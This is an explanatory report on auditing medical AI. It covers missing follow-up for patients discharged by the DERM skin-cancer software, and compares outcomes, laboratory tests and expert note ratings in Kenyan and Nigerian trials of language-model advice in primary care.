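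## Skin lesions discharged by AI: patients who leave follow-up

Hospitals can follow intensive care patients until they recover or die, but a patient whom software sends home may never come back, so the hospital may not find out if the software was wrong. The English NHS already takes this risk with skin cancer by letting software called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) clear patients without a dermatologist looking at the lesion. Others have proposed something similar for normal chest X-rays.

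*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, already use DERM, a skin cancer AI made by the London company Skin Analytics. It also reports that DERM goes live in all 18 trusts in South East England from autumn 2026. Skin Analytics says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers.

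### From photograph to discharge

The pathway begins when a GP refers a patient urgently for suspected skin cancer. A healthcare assistant or photographer takes close-ups of up to three lesions using a smartphone fitted with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin. DERM then puts each lesion in one of seven classes: melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths; squamous cell carcinoma; basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads; two pre-cancerous conditions; atypical moles; and benign lesions. If a lesion could belong to several classes, DERM reports the most serious one, even when a harmless one is more likely.

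If DERM classifies any of a patient's lesions as something other than benign, an NHS dermatologist reviews the photographs and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy. The dermatologist also reviews lesions that DERM can't assess, including those wider than 15 mm, open sores, and anything on the palms, soles or nails.

If DERM classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. NHS England, in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, expects this in around 30% of cases. These patients receive their results and advice to seek help if a lesion keeps changing. Hospitals new to DERM may start with a "second read", in which a dermatologist checks each discharge, and drop it once they are confident in the system.

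A dermatologist or a biopsy can correct a false alarm from DERM, but a wrong discharge is discovered only if the patient notices a change, a GP refers her again, and someone connects the two visits. Like the emergency patients whom doctors never tested for a heart attack, she has no test result. She has also left the hospital's care, so any later diagnosis may be in records that the auditor never sees.

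### Approval and NICE's conditions

In June 2022, DERM was the first dermatology AI to gain a Class IIa UKCA mark, a UK certificate for medical devices. It has since gained a European CE mark as a Class III device, the highest class. NHS England requires one of these marks before software may make such decisions alone.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. Its committee at first recommended only more research, but NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while its manufacturer gathers evidence. Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance, and a health professional must review the lesions of patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data.

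NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) separates essential evidence from evidence that would be helpful. Since an update in March 2026, the essential evidence has been DERM's effect on workload and the care pathway, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs to the second category. The plan includes data on diagnostic accuracy, but doesn't specifically include later cancers among discharged patients. NICE could therefore recommend DERM for routine use without anyone having checked whether discharged patients were later diagnosed with cancer.

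The evidence is mixed on whether DERM speeds up diagnosis, which is one of the main arguments for using it. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues examined 24 trusts and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis.

### How the studies decided who had cancer

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on DERM's use at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. The researchers, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, had final diagnoses for 8,571 lesions. Version A of the software identified 96.0% of the cancers in Birmingham and 99.3% in West Suffolk. Version B, which replaced it in April 2022, identified 246 of 248 cancers across both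 sites and labelled the other two pre-cancerous, so those patients still saw a dermatologist.

A lesion counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it. For other lesions, the researchers accepted a dermatologist's opinion when there was no biopsy. A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics gave every discharge a second read at the time.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM would have discharged | 1,561 | 1,783 |
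| Second reader disagreed and referred the patient | 583 | 734 |
| Skin cancers found among those referrals | 12 | 0 |
| Patients who went home after the second read | 978 | 1,049 |

For the 2,027 patients in the last row, the "true" diagnosis was the second reader's opinion of the same smartphone photographs, so a melanoma that looked harmless to both DERM and the dermatologist would count as a correct discharge.

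Thomas and colleagues also looked for patients who returned with cancer in a lesion that DERM had cleared, and found none. They counted a cancer as missed if the patient returned within six months, which is a short window for slow-growing tumours. Such a search can also overlook patients who went to a different hospital, and in their recommendations they ask whether patients will always return by the same route.

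Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) wrote a commentary on the study under the same title, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. They pointed out that between the two periods the recorded cancer rate fell from 15.9% to 8.0% of patients in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. They suspected that many later patients were still waiting for biopsies or results. They also objected that nearly a quarter of patients had no DERM assessment and that the study did not break down the reasons.

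Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, gave the reasons, most often that the lesion was too large or was an open sore. They also agreed that results were missing from the second period and that more missed cancers might emerge. The missing results matter most for the zero in the table. Of the 734 patients whom the second reader referred in that period, hospital dermatologists discharged 270, leaving 464 who might still have needed a biopsy or follow-up. The equivalent group for version A had 377 patients, and the 12 cancers came from the referrals in version A's period. Version B may well be better, but cancers that nobody had yet confirmed could explain some of the improvement.

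Larger datasets have the same gap. NICE reviewed company data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had outcomes that could be used to calculate sensitivity, which was 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. Stanciuc reports that in the company's latest monitoring figures, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. Skin Analytics (2026) says that laboratory examination of tissue validates every cancer DERM detects, but this check cannot identify the cancers DERM missed.

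NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) compares negative predictive values, meaning the share of cleared lesions that were not melanoma. The value was 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person, or 2 and 11 missed melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions. The comparison is fair only if researchers looked equally hard for missed melanomas in both groups. Both values are also high partly because melanoma is rare. In Birmingham, 2.2% of the lesions that version B assessed were melanomas, so clearing every lesion would have given a negative predictive value of 97.8%.

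A hospital that drops the second read also loses the only diagnosis discharged patients had. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that follows these patients through cancer registry records.

### Tracing patients through a cancer registry

NICE's plan names England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service as a possible source of data. A national registry can pick up a melanoma diagnosed at a different hospital from the one that used DERM. An audit could work like this:

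1. List every patient DERM discharged, with the NHS number, date of birth, discharge date, software version and position of the lesion.
2. Check population and death records to find out who still lives in England and who has died.
3. Search the cancer registry for skin cancers diagnosed within the outcome window, matching on NHS number and date of birth, or on name and postcode if the number is missing.
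4. Read the pathology report for each match to see whether the cancer was in the lesion that DERM cleared.

The second step is easy to overlook, but a cancer registry lists only people with cancer, so a patient who isn't in it may be healthy or may have moved abroad. The fourth step is needed because a new melanoma elsewhere on the body is not DERM's error. Even a cancer in the same place may have developed after the photograph, as some interval breast cancers do after a mammogram. Running the same search on patients whom dermatologists discharged would show how many later cancers to expect. In its plan, NICE already suggests comparing services that use DERM with services that don't.

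Linkage would still miss some cancers. The registry may have no record of a lesion removed at a private clinic, and almost certainly won't have one if the lesion was removed at a hospital abroad. A mistyped NHS number can prevent a match, and a false match can assign a cancer to the wrong patient. If one true match in 20 failed at random, the audit would find 95% of the cancers. The error would be harder to correct if failures were concentrated among people who often move or change their names.

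Registration also takes time because laboratories have to send reports and registry staff have to process them. An auditor who searches on the day the outcome window closes will miss the most recent diagnoses. Basal cell carcinoma is a particular problem because national data on it have only recently become available, as Thomas and colleagues note in their reply.

Deaths from other causes pose a different problem. Between 11% and 18% of the lesions in the Birmingham and West Suffolk groups belonged to people aged 80 or over. If one of them dies of a stroke three months after discharge, the auditor knows what happened to him, so he is not lost to follow-up. But if he had an undiagnosed melanoma, nobody will ever diagnose it. Counting him as free of melanoma is correct when measuring how many discharged patients later received a diagnosis, but it may undercount those who had melanoma when DERM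 discharged them.

### Bounds

Suppose DERM discharges 10,000 patients and the auditor can link 8,000 of them to reliable records, which show 16 melanomas. The outcomes of the other 2,000 are unknown. Suppose also that DERM correctly flagged 600 other patients with melanoma over the same period, and that all the melanomas diagnosed later were present at discharge.

| Assumed risk among the unlinked | Their melanomas | All missed melanomas | Rate per 1,000 discharged | DERM's sensitivity |
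|---|---|---|---|---|
| None has melanoma | 0 | 16 | 1.6 | 97.4% |
| Same as the linked | 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 96.8% |
| Five times higher | 20 | 36 | 3.6 | 94.3% |
| All have melanoma | 2,000 | 2,016 | 201.6 | 22.9% |

Skin Analytics set DERM's thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas. In this example, we can't tell whether DERM met that target without knowing how many of the 2,000 untraced people had melanoma.

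The first and last rows are bounds, the lowest and highest rates that the records allow. They require no assumption about why patients are missing. In the report's notation, where *R* = 1 means that the auditor knows the outcome, the true rate P(*Y* = 1) lies between

P(*Y* = 1, *R* = 1) and P(*Y* = 1, *R* = 1) + P(*R* = 0)

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of patients who are unlinked, here 20%, so auditing more patients would not narrow it if a fifth were still missing. A larger audit would reduce the additional uncertainty due to chance. With only 16 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among linked patients runs from about 1.1 to 3.2 per 1,000.

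Assuming that all 2,000 unlinked patients have melanoma is unrealistic, so an auditor can set a lower ceiling on their risk. If their risk is *k* times that of the linked patients, the overall rate per 1,000 is 1.6 + 0.4*k*. If *k* is at most five, the rate is between 1.6 and 3.6. The ceiling is an assumption, but readers can see it and dispute it. They can also work out what value of *k* would change the verdict. Here, DERM would fall short of 95% if *k* were about four.

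Tracing even a small share of the unlinked patients can greatly narrow the range of possible melanoma rates. Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the 2,000 at random, reaches all of them, and finds no melanomas. The risk among the unlinked patients is then unlikely to exceed about 1.5%, so they probably have no more than 30 melanomas in total. That lowers the upper limit on the overall rate from 201.6 to about 4.6 per 1,000, before allowing for chance among the linked patients. In practice, some of the 200 would not answer, and they may be the ones most likely to have melanoma.

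### Weighting by the chance of being followed

Inverse-probability weighting, which can estimate the risk of readmission without support, also works for missing outcomes. Each linked patient gets a weight of

1 / P(*R* = 1 | *X*)

Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 spend part of each year abroad, where they get more sun and are harder to trace.

| | Discharged | Linked | Melanomas found | Weight | Weighted melanomas |
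|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In England all year | 7,500 | 6,750 | 9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Abroad for part of the year | 2,500 | 1,250 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 16 | | 24 |

The weighted rate is 2.4 per 1,000, compared with 2.0 among the linked patients. Weighting gives the auditor a single estimate instead of a range, but the estimate is valid only if linked and unlinked patients with the same measured features (those in the same row) have the same risk.

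That would be false if some patients left NHS care to have a private dermatologist remove a growing mole. Having melanoma would then make a patient more likely to be unlinked, and 2.4 would be too low. The linked records cannot show whether this has happened. Weighting also cannot account for a group with no linked patients, such as people who have emigrated permanently.

Analysts of randomised trials have the same choice between weights and bounds when one group loses more patients than the other, as happened in a Kenyan trial of language-model advice.

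### How far missing outcomes can mislead

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, give an early measure of how large the error can be. They simulated 10,000 patients and a model that knew each patient's exact risk, then hid some of the outcomes under five rules. When every outcome was known, the model's AUROC was 0.84 and its positive predictive value was 0.75.

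| Outcomes more likely to be known | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Predicted risks appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Patients whose outcome was hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Patients whose outcome was easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| Patients without the outcome | 0.84 | 0.61 | Too high |
| Patients with the outcome | 0.84 | 0.86 | Too low |

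When mostly hard cases remain in follow-up, the model has few easy pairs to rank, so its AUROC falls. If the chance that an outcome is missing depends only on the outcome itself, the ranking is unaffected, but the observed event rate is wrong, which distorts measured calibration. An auditor who checks only AUROC or only calibration could therefore miss the problem.

Weighting recovered the correct figures in every case because Corbin and colleagues had set the chance of each outcome being hidden, which a real auditor has to estimate. The sizes of the errors also depend on rules the researchers invented, so they show what is possible rather than what has happened with DERM.

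Whether a patient's outcome is missing depends mostly on DERM's own decision, since patients it flags are much more likely to have a biopsy. Suppose DERM flags 600 melanomas and misses 32, and the hospital learns of all 600 but only half of the 32. DERM's sensitivity would appear to be 97.4% when it was really 94.9%.

Corbin and colleagues found a similar effect, in the opposite direction, with models trained on real hospital records to predict the results of three blood tests. In their simulation, doctors received alerts to skip tests with predictable results. The skipped tests produced no outcomes, so mostly hard-to-predict cases remained for evaluation. This made the AUROC appear up to 20% lower than it was, and a hospital might have scrapped a model that was working as intended.

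Later work has also relied on simulated loss. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found that models trained only on patients with known outcomes could perform much worse on the whole population. They train a second network, or a second part of the same one, to recognise people who resemble the patients with known outcomes, and make predictions only for those people rather than correcting for the missing patients. This avoids unsupported claims about everyone else, but leaves them without a prediction. It also assumes, as weighting does, that recorded features explain who is missing. Their PubMed search found 14,023 articles on risk prediction with machine learning. Only 138 also matched a search for selection or participant bias, and three of those discussed the problem and offered solutions, each specific to its own setting.

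Corbin and colleagues addressed the problem with the blood tests by withholding a random share of the alerts, 5% in one simulation, and giving the resulting outcomes extra weight. The equivalent for DERM would be to have a dermatologist see a random 5% of the patients it clears, much like testing a random sample of the emergency patients whom doctors send home.

This check is limited because missed melanomas are rare. Of 10,000 cleared patients, 500 would see a dermatologist, and at a rate of 2 per 1,000, only one of them would have a melanoma. Finding none would rule out a rate above about 6 per 1,000. The check could therefore expose a serious failure within weeks, but an auditor would still need to follow thousands of patients through the registry to distinguish a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 from one of 3.6 per 1,000.

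## Language-model advice in primary care: outcomes, laboratory tests and expert review compared

A laboratory can confirm a melanoma, so an auditor of DERM at least knows which disease to look for. Software that advises on every patient in a primary care clinic has no single outcome to check, because patients come with problems as different as a cough and high blood pressure. Most will also feel better within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Two studies published in 2026, from Kenya and Nigeria, tested advice from large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In both, doctors who read the notes preferred those written with AI, but the researchers found little or no benefit when they looked at the patients themselves.

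### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. As an officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which checks them for errors and gaps. The tool then shows a green signal if the model found none, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The officer can copy the model's suggestions into the record, change them or ignore them.

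The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They randomised officers instead of patients so that no officer would apply lessons from the advice to patients in the control group. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and daily if nobody answered. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event, using summaries that did not reveal the group. They decided whether it was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint,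 and a third member settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

This outcome is partly a process measure, because the panel had to judge whether a prescription was inappropriate or a diagnosis had been missed. But the panel judged only reported events. The count would probably not include an officer's needless antibiotic prescription if the patient recovered and had no complaint.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

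Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), giving a raw odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse with AI. The trial's main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13), which favours AI. News reports differed in which figures they used. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the AI group had more of them.

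A raw total can reverse the result at every clinic if the two groups see their patients in different places. In this invented example, AI cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.80%) |

The total is higher with AI only because more of the AI group's patients went to clinic B, where failures are more common for everyone.

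Patients were split just as unevenly in the real trial. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman did worse for other reasons, the raw totals would make AI look worse than it was. The paper's tables don't give the failures at each clinic, so readers can't check this directly. Adjusting for officers also matters because it keeps a few officers with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

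The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the model behind it was fitted to only 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### How many patients a larger trial would need

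The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure with AI to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the failure rate without AI was 2%, as their sample-size calculation had assumed. The greater problem was that they designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which few forms of advice are likely to achieve. If AI Consult lowers the odds by 23%, a trial with this precision had only about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result.

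The next table gives the approximate total number of patients across both groups needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level.

| Outcome | Rate without AI | Reduction in odds | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | About half | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 23% | 26,000 |
| Death or hospitalisation | 0.37% | 23% | 144,000 |

These figures apply if every patient is independent of the others. The researchers assumed that clustering, the similarity among patients of the same officer, would raise the number of patients needed by half, which would bring the figure in the second row to about 40,000.

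Of all the outcomes, death and hospitalisation leave the least room for judgement, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is consistent with anything from a large benefit to nearly double the odds of these outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that about 139,000 people would be needed. WEMU's article gives that figure for treatment failures, but it is much closer to the table's figure for death and hospitalisation.

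### What 90 lost patients could change

The researchers lost 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, and left them out of the analysis. Together they make up less than 1% of the patients, but failures are so rare that even this small number matters. The same bounds that applied to untraced skin patients show how much:

| Assumption about the lost patients | Failures with AI | Failures without AI | Difference per 1,000 |
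|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 102 of 4,693 | 94 of 4,654 | 1.5 more with AI |
| Five times the usual failure rate in both groups | about 109 of 4,754 | about 97 of 4,683 | 2.2 more with AI |
| All 61 failed, none of the 29 did | 163 of 4,754 | 94 of 4,683 | 14.2 more with AI |
| None of the 61 failed, all 29 did | 102 of 4,754 | 123 of 4,683 | 4.8 fewer with AI |

The gap between the bounds is 19 failures per 1,000, which is wider than the range due to chance in the trial's adjusted analysis (from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more). If adjustment changed these raw results in the same proportion as it changed the published one, the odds ratio would be between 0.58 and 1.24.

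Neither extreme is plausible. On the same rough scaling, AI's apparent advantage would disappear only if about 30 of the 61 patients lost from the AI group had failed and none of the 29 lost from the other group had, so the lost patients probably did not decide the result. The imbalance is still odd, because if losses were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 trials. The patients and the callers did not know who had AI, so the most likely explanation is that patients were harder to reach at some of the clinics where the AI group saw more patients.

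Few patients were lost to follow-up, partly because the researchers did not enrol anyone who was unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls. They also excluded people who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. These exclusions don't bias the comparison between the groups, but the result may not apply to people without a phone or to the sickest patients, for whom good advice might matter most.

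The analysis also left out 254 patients who saw more than one officer in the same group. The paper lists follow-up reviews among the reasons for protocol deviations, so some of these patients may have come back because they were still ill. The two groups lost nearly equal numbers, 130 with AI and 124 without, which limits the possible distortion.

### What reviewers of the notes found

The same panel of family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, without knowing which officers had used AI. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher with AI for diagnosis (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%), 71% higher for treatment plan (25% to 134%) and 68% higher for completeness. These differences were clear even though the ratings covered only a fifth of the trial's patients.

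The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. In 71.6%, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified. The advice might therefore have had a larger effect if officers had used it better.

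The researchers did not find this improvement when they checked specific decisions against a rule. Among patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more, officers used antibiotics correctly for 42% with AI and 46% without. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with AI and 5.5% without. The groups were small, particularly for fever, and both differences could be due to chance. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient with AI, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

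An earlier study at Penda had a similar pattern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a quality improvement study rather than a trial, though Penda randomly assigned officers within each clinic to work with or without AI. It covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded it and employed several of the researchers. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Two physicians rating the same note agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

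Patients' own reports hardly differed between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no recorded answer, so the bounds on this difference would be far too wide to be useful.

The earlier study may also have weakened the later trial. Korom and colleagues found that officers learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The trial began four days after that study ended. Unless the trial's statistician took earlier access into account, about half of the control group could have spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult. If those officers retained what they had learned, the trial's two groups would have differed less than officers with and without the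 tool normally do.

### The Nigerian study

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, took a different approach at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. They obtained a plan with AI and a plan without it for the same patient, and treated nobody according to either. The model was GPT-4, according to the replication package that Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) posted. Each of the 660 visits had the same steps:

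1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, including any tests and what to prescribe if they were positive.
2. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered extra laboratory tests, with results that came back after the patient had gone home.
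5. The physician looked at those results and then rated both of the health worker's plans, labelled only A and B.

This design avoids treatment confounding, because the model's advice could not change the patient's care or test results. It also removes differences between patients, who serve as their own comparison. But the design can't show whether anyone would have recovered faster.

In response to the advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans and the diagnoses in 41%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw much less improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a medicine (by 2.5 percentage points) or an instruction to the patient (by 2.2 points), but they included more tests that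 the physicians thought useless.

Three academic physicians who had not met the patients then reviewed the plans for 59 patients, two reviewers per patient. They also had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. The next table shows the change in percentage points from the original plans to the revised ones, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

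| Plans with | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 | On-site physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Short-term harm | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) | −1.8 (−5.1 to 1.5) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) |

The academics clearly preferred the revised plans and the on-site physicians did not, but comparing a significant result with a non-significant one makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. For the risk of long-term harm, the two groups' estimates for the same 59 patients are close, and the academics' estimate is more precise. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently,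 so the academics' result can't be extended to all patients.

Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risk. The physicians may have thought that treatment wouldn't work for the patient they had just met, or that it was unrelated to her reason for coming. The clinics' instructions to the model described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition.

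### Tests that did not depend on a doctor's order

The laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the plans. Research staff offered a malaria test to anyone who reported a fever in the past 24 hours, a urine test to women and girls aged seven or over with urinary symptoms, and an anaemia test to adults with symptoms such as lasting tiredness or dizziness. They offered these tests even if neither the health worker nor the physician had ordered one, which largely avoids the selective labels of the heart attack study.

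Some patients declined, and results were missing for 85 of the 660 people eligible for malaria screening. The researchers also counted people without symptoms as negative unless the physician had ordered a test, so they would miss an infection or anaemia that caused no symptoms.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Original plan ordered the test | 13 | 2 | 4 |
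| Revised plan ordered the test | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| On-site physician ordered the test | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients counted as negative | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Original plan ordered the test | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Revised plan ordered the test | 278 | 38 | 60 |

Of the 79 patients who had one of the three conditions, the original plans would have tested 19 for it and the revised plans 20. The advice removed 22 unnecessary malaria tests but added 36 tests for the other two conditions in patients counted as negative. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions hardly changed.

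In the one malaria case that the revised plans lost, the model had told the health worker to confirm a positive test before treating. The health worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. A reviewer who read only the model's advice would have approved of it.

The table also shows that the on-site physicians are an imperfect standard. Before the extra results arrived, they had ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia. Closer agreement with them is therefore not always an improvement, although they knew the results when they rated the plans. The tests also have limits, because 79 positive results may be too few to detect a modest improvement, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

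Part of the problem was that the model received only what the health worker had written down. When the researchers replaced the health worker's record of symptoms with the physician's, the number of test suggestions that matched the physician's decisions rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient. The model's advice on medicines did not improve significantly. Health workers also did little to filter out unhelpful suggestions. They followed about a third of all suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all suggestions. These percentages depend on classifications by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model.

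### Better care or better notes?

One explanation for the gap is that AI improves care in ways that outcome measures are too coarse to detect. The ratings in the 2025 Kenyan study imply that about 57% of visits without AI involved a treatment error, yet about a week later only 4.3% of the patients who answered said they were not feeling better. Most of those errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed in that time. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have illnesses that pass on their own, so even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may change outcomes very little.

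A simple calculation supports him. If every treatment failure in the trial resulted from a treatment error, and AI prevented 13% of those errors, the reduction found in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.8%. A trial would need about 130,000 patients, after allowing for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If only half of the failures came from errors, it would need more than half a million. The Kenyan trial therefore could not have confirmed the benefit that note reviewers reported, even if the benefit was entirely real.

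A short outcome window also excludes some of the most valuable decisions. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had sent him home, the missed defect would have counted as a treatment failure only if someone had discovered it within 14 days.

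The other explanation is that reviewers reward better writing. A reviewer can't tell whether an officer never asked a question or asked it and didn't record the answer, and AI Consult prompts officers to record more. In the 2025 study, notes in the AI group were typically about 600 characters long by the end, compared with 490 in the other group. Errors fell most, by 32%, in history-taking, the category that depends most on what the officer wrote. OpenAI's own models also rated the same kind of notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also been assessing the notes during the visits. In the later trial, officers could copy the model's wording into the record, so the blinded panel was sometimes rating text that the model had written.

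Longer notes can also reflect better care. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. Officers may have spent some of the extra time asking useful questions. In the trial, however, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

The outcomes may be biased as well as coarse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A patient who goes home without the antibiotic she wanted may be more likely to look for another clinician. If AI persuades officers to prescribe fewer needless drugs, a measure that counts visits to other clinicians could record some of the improvement as failure. The analysis was unplanned, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that outcomes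 are always the more trustworthy measure.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Better note-writing can't explain the lower spending on antibiotics, so officers did change some of what they did. But the Nigerian tests and the Kenyan checks on specific conditions showed no gains in diagnosis or treatment to match the large gains in note ratings.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

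The cheapest test would use existing notes. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the 2,000 reviewed cases, with their ratings, within a year of publication. Researchers could reduce each note to a standard list of symptoms, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions, then ask new reviewers to rate the lists. If the AI group's advantage disappeared, the original reviewers had probably been responding to the writing. Researchers could also have an editor improve the control group's notes without changing any decisions, then measure how much the ratings rose. Neither test could recover symptoms that the officer noticed but didn't record.

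Researchers could avoid relying on the notes by sending trained actors to the clinics with a rehearsed illness. The officers would consent beforehand but wouldn't be told which patients were actors. The correct treatment would be known in advance, and the actor could report what the officer asked and prescribed. If officers treated 40% of these cases correctly without AI and 50% with it, about 770 visits would be enough to detect the difference, before allowing for clustering. Actors can't fake a fever or a heart murmur, though, so this method would test only conditions that an officer can recognise mainly from the patient's answers.

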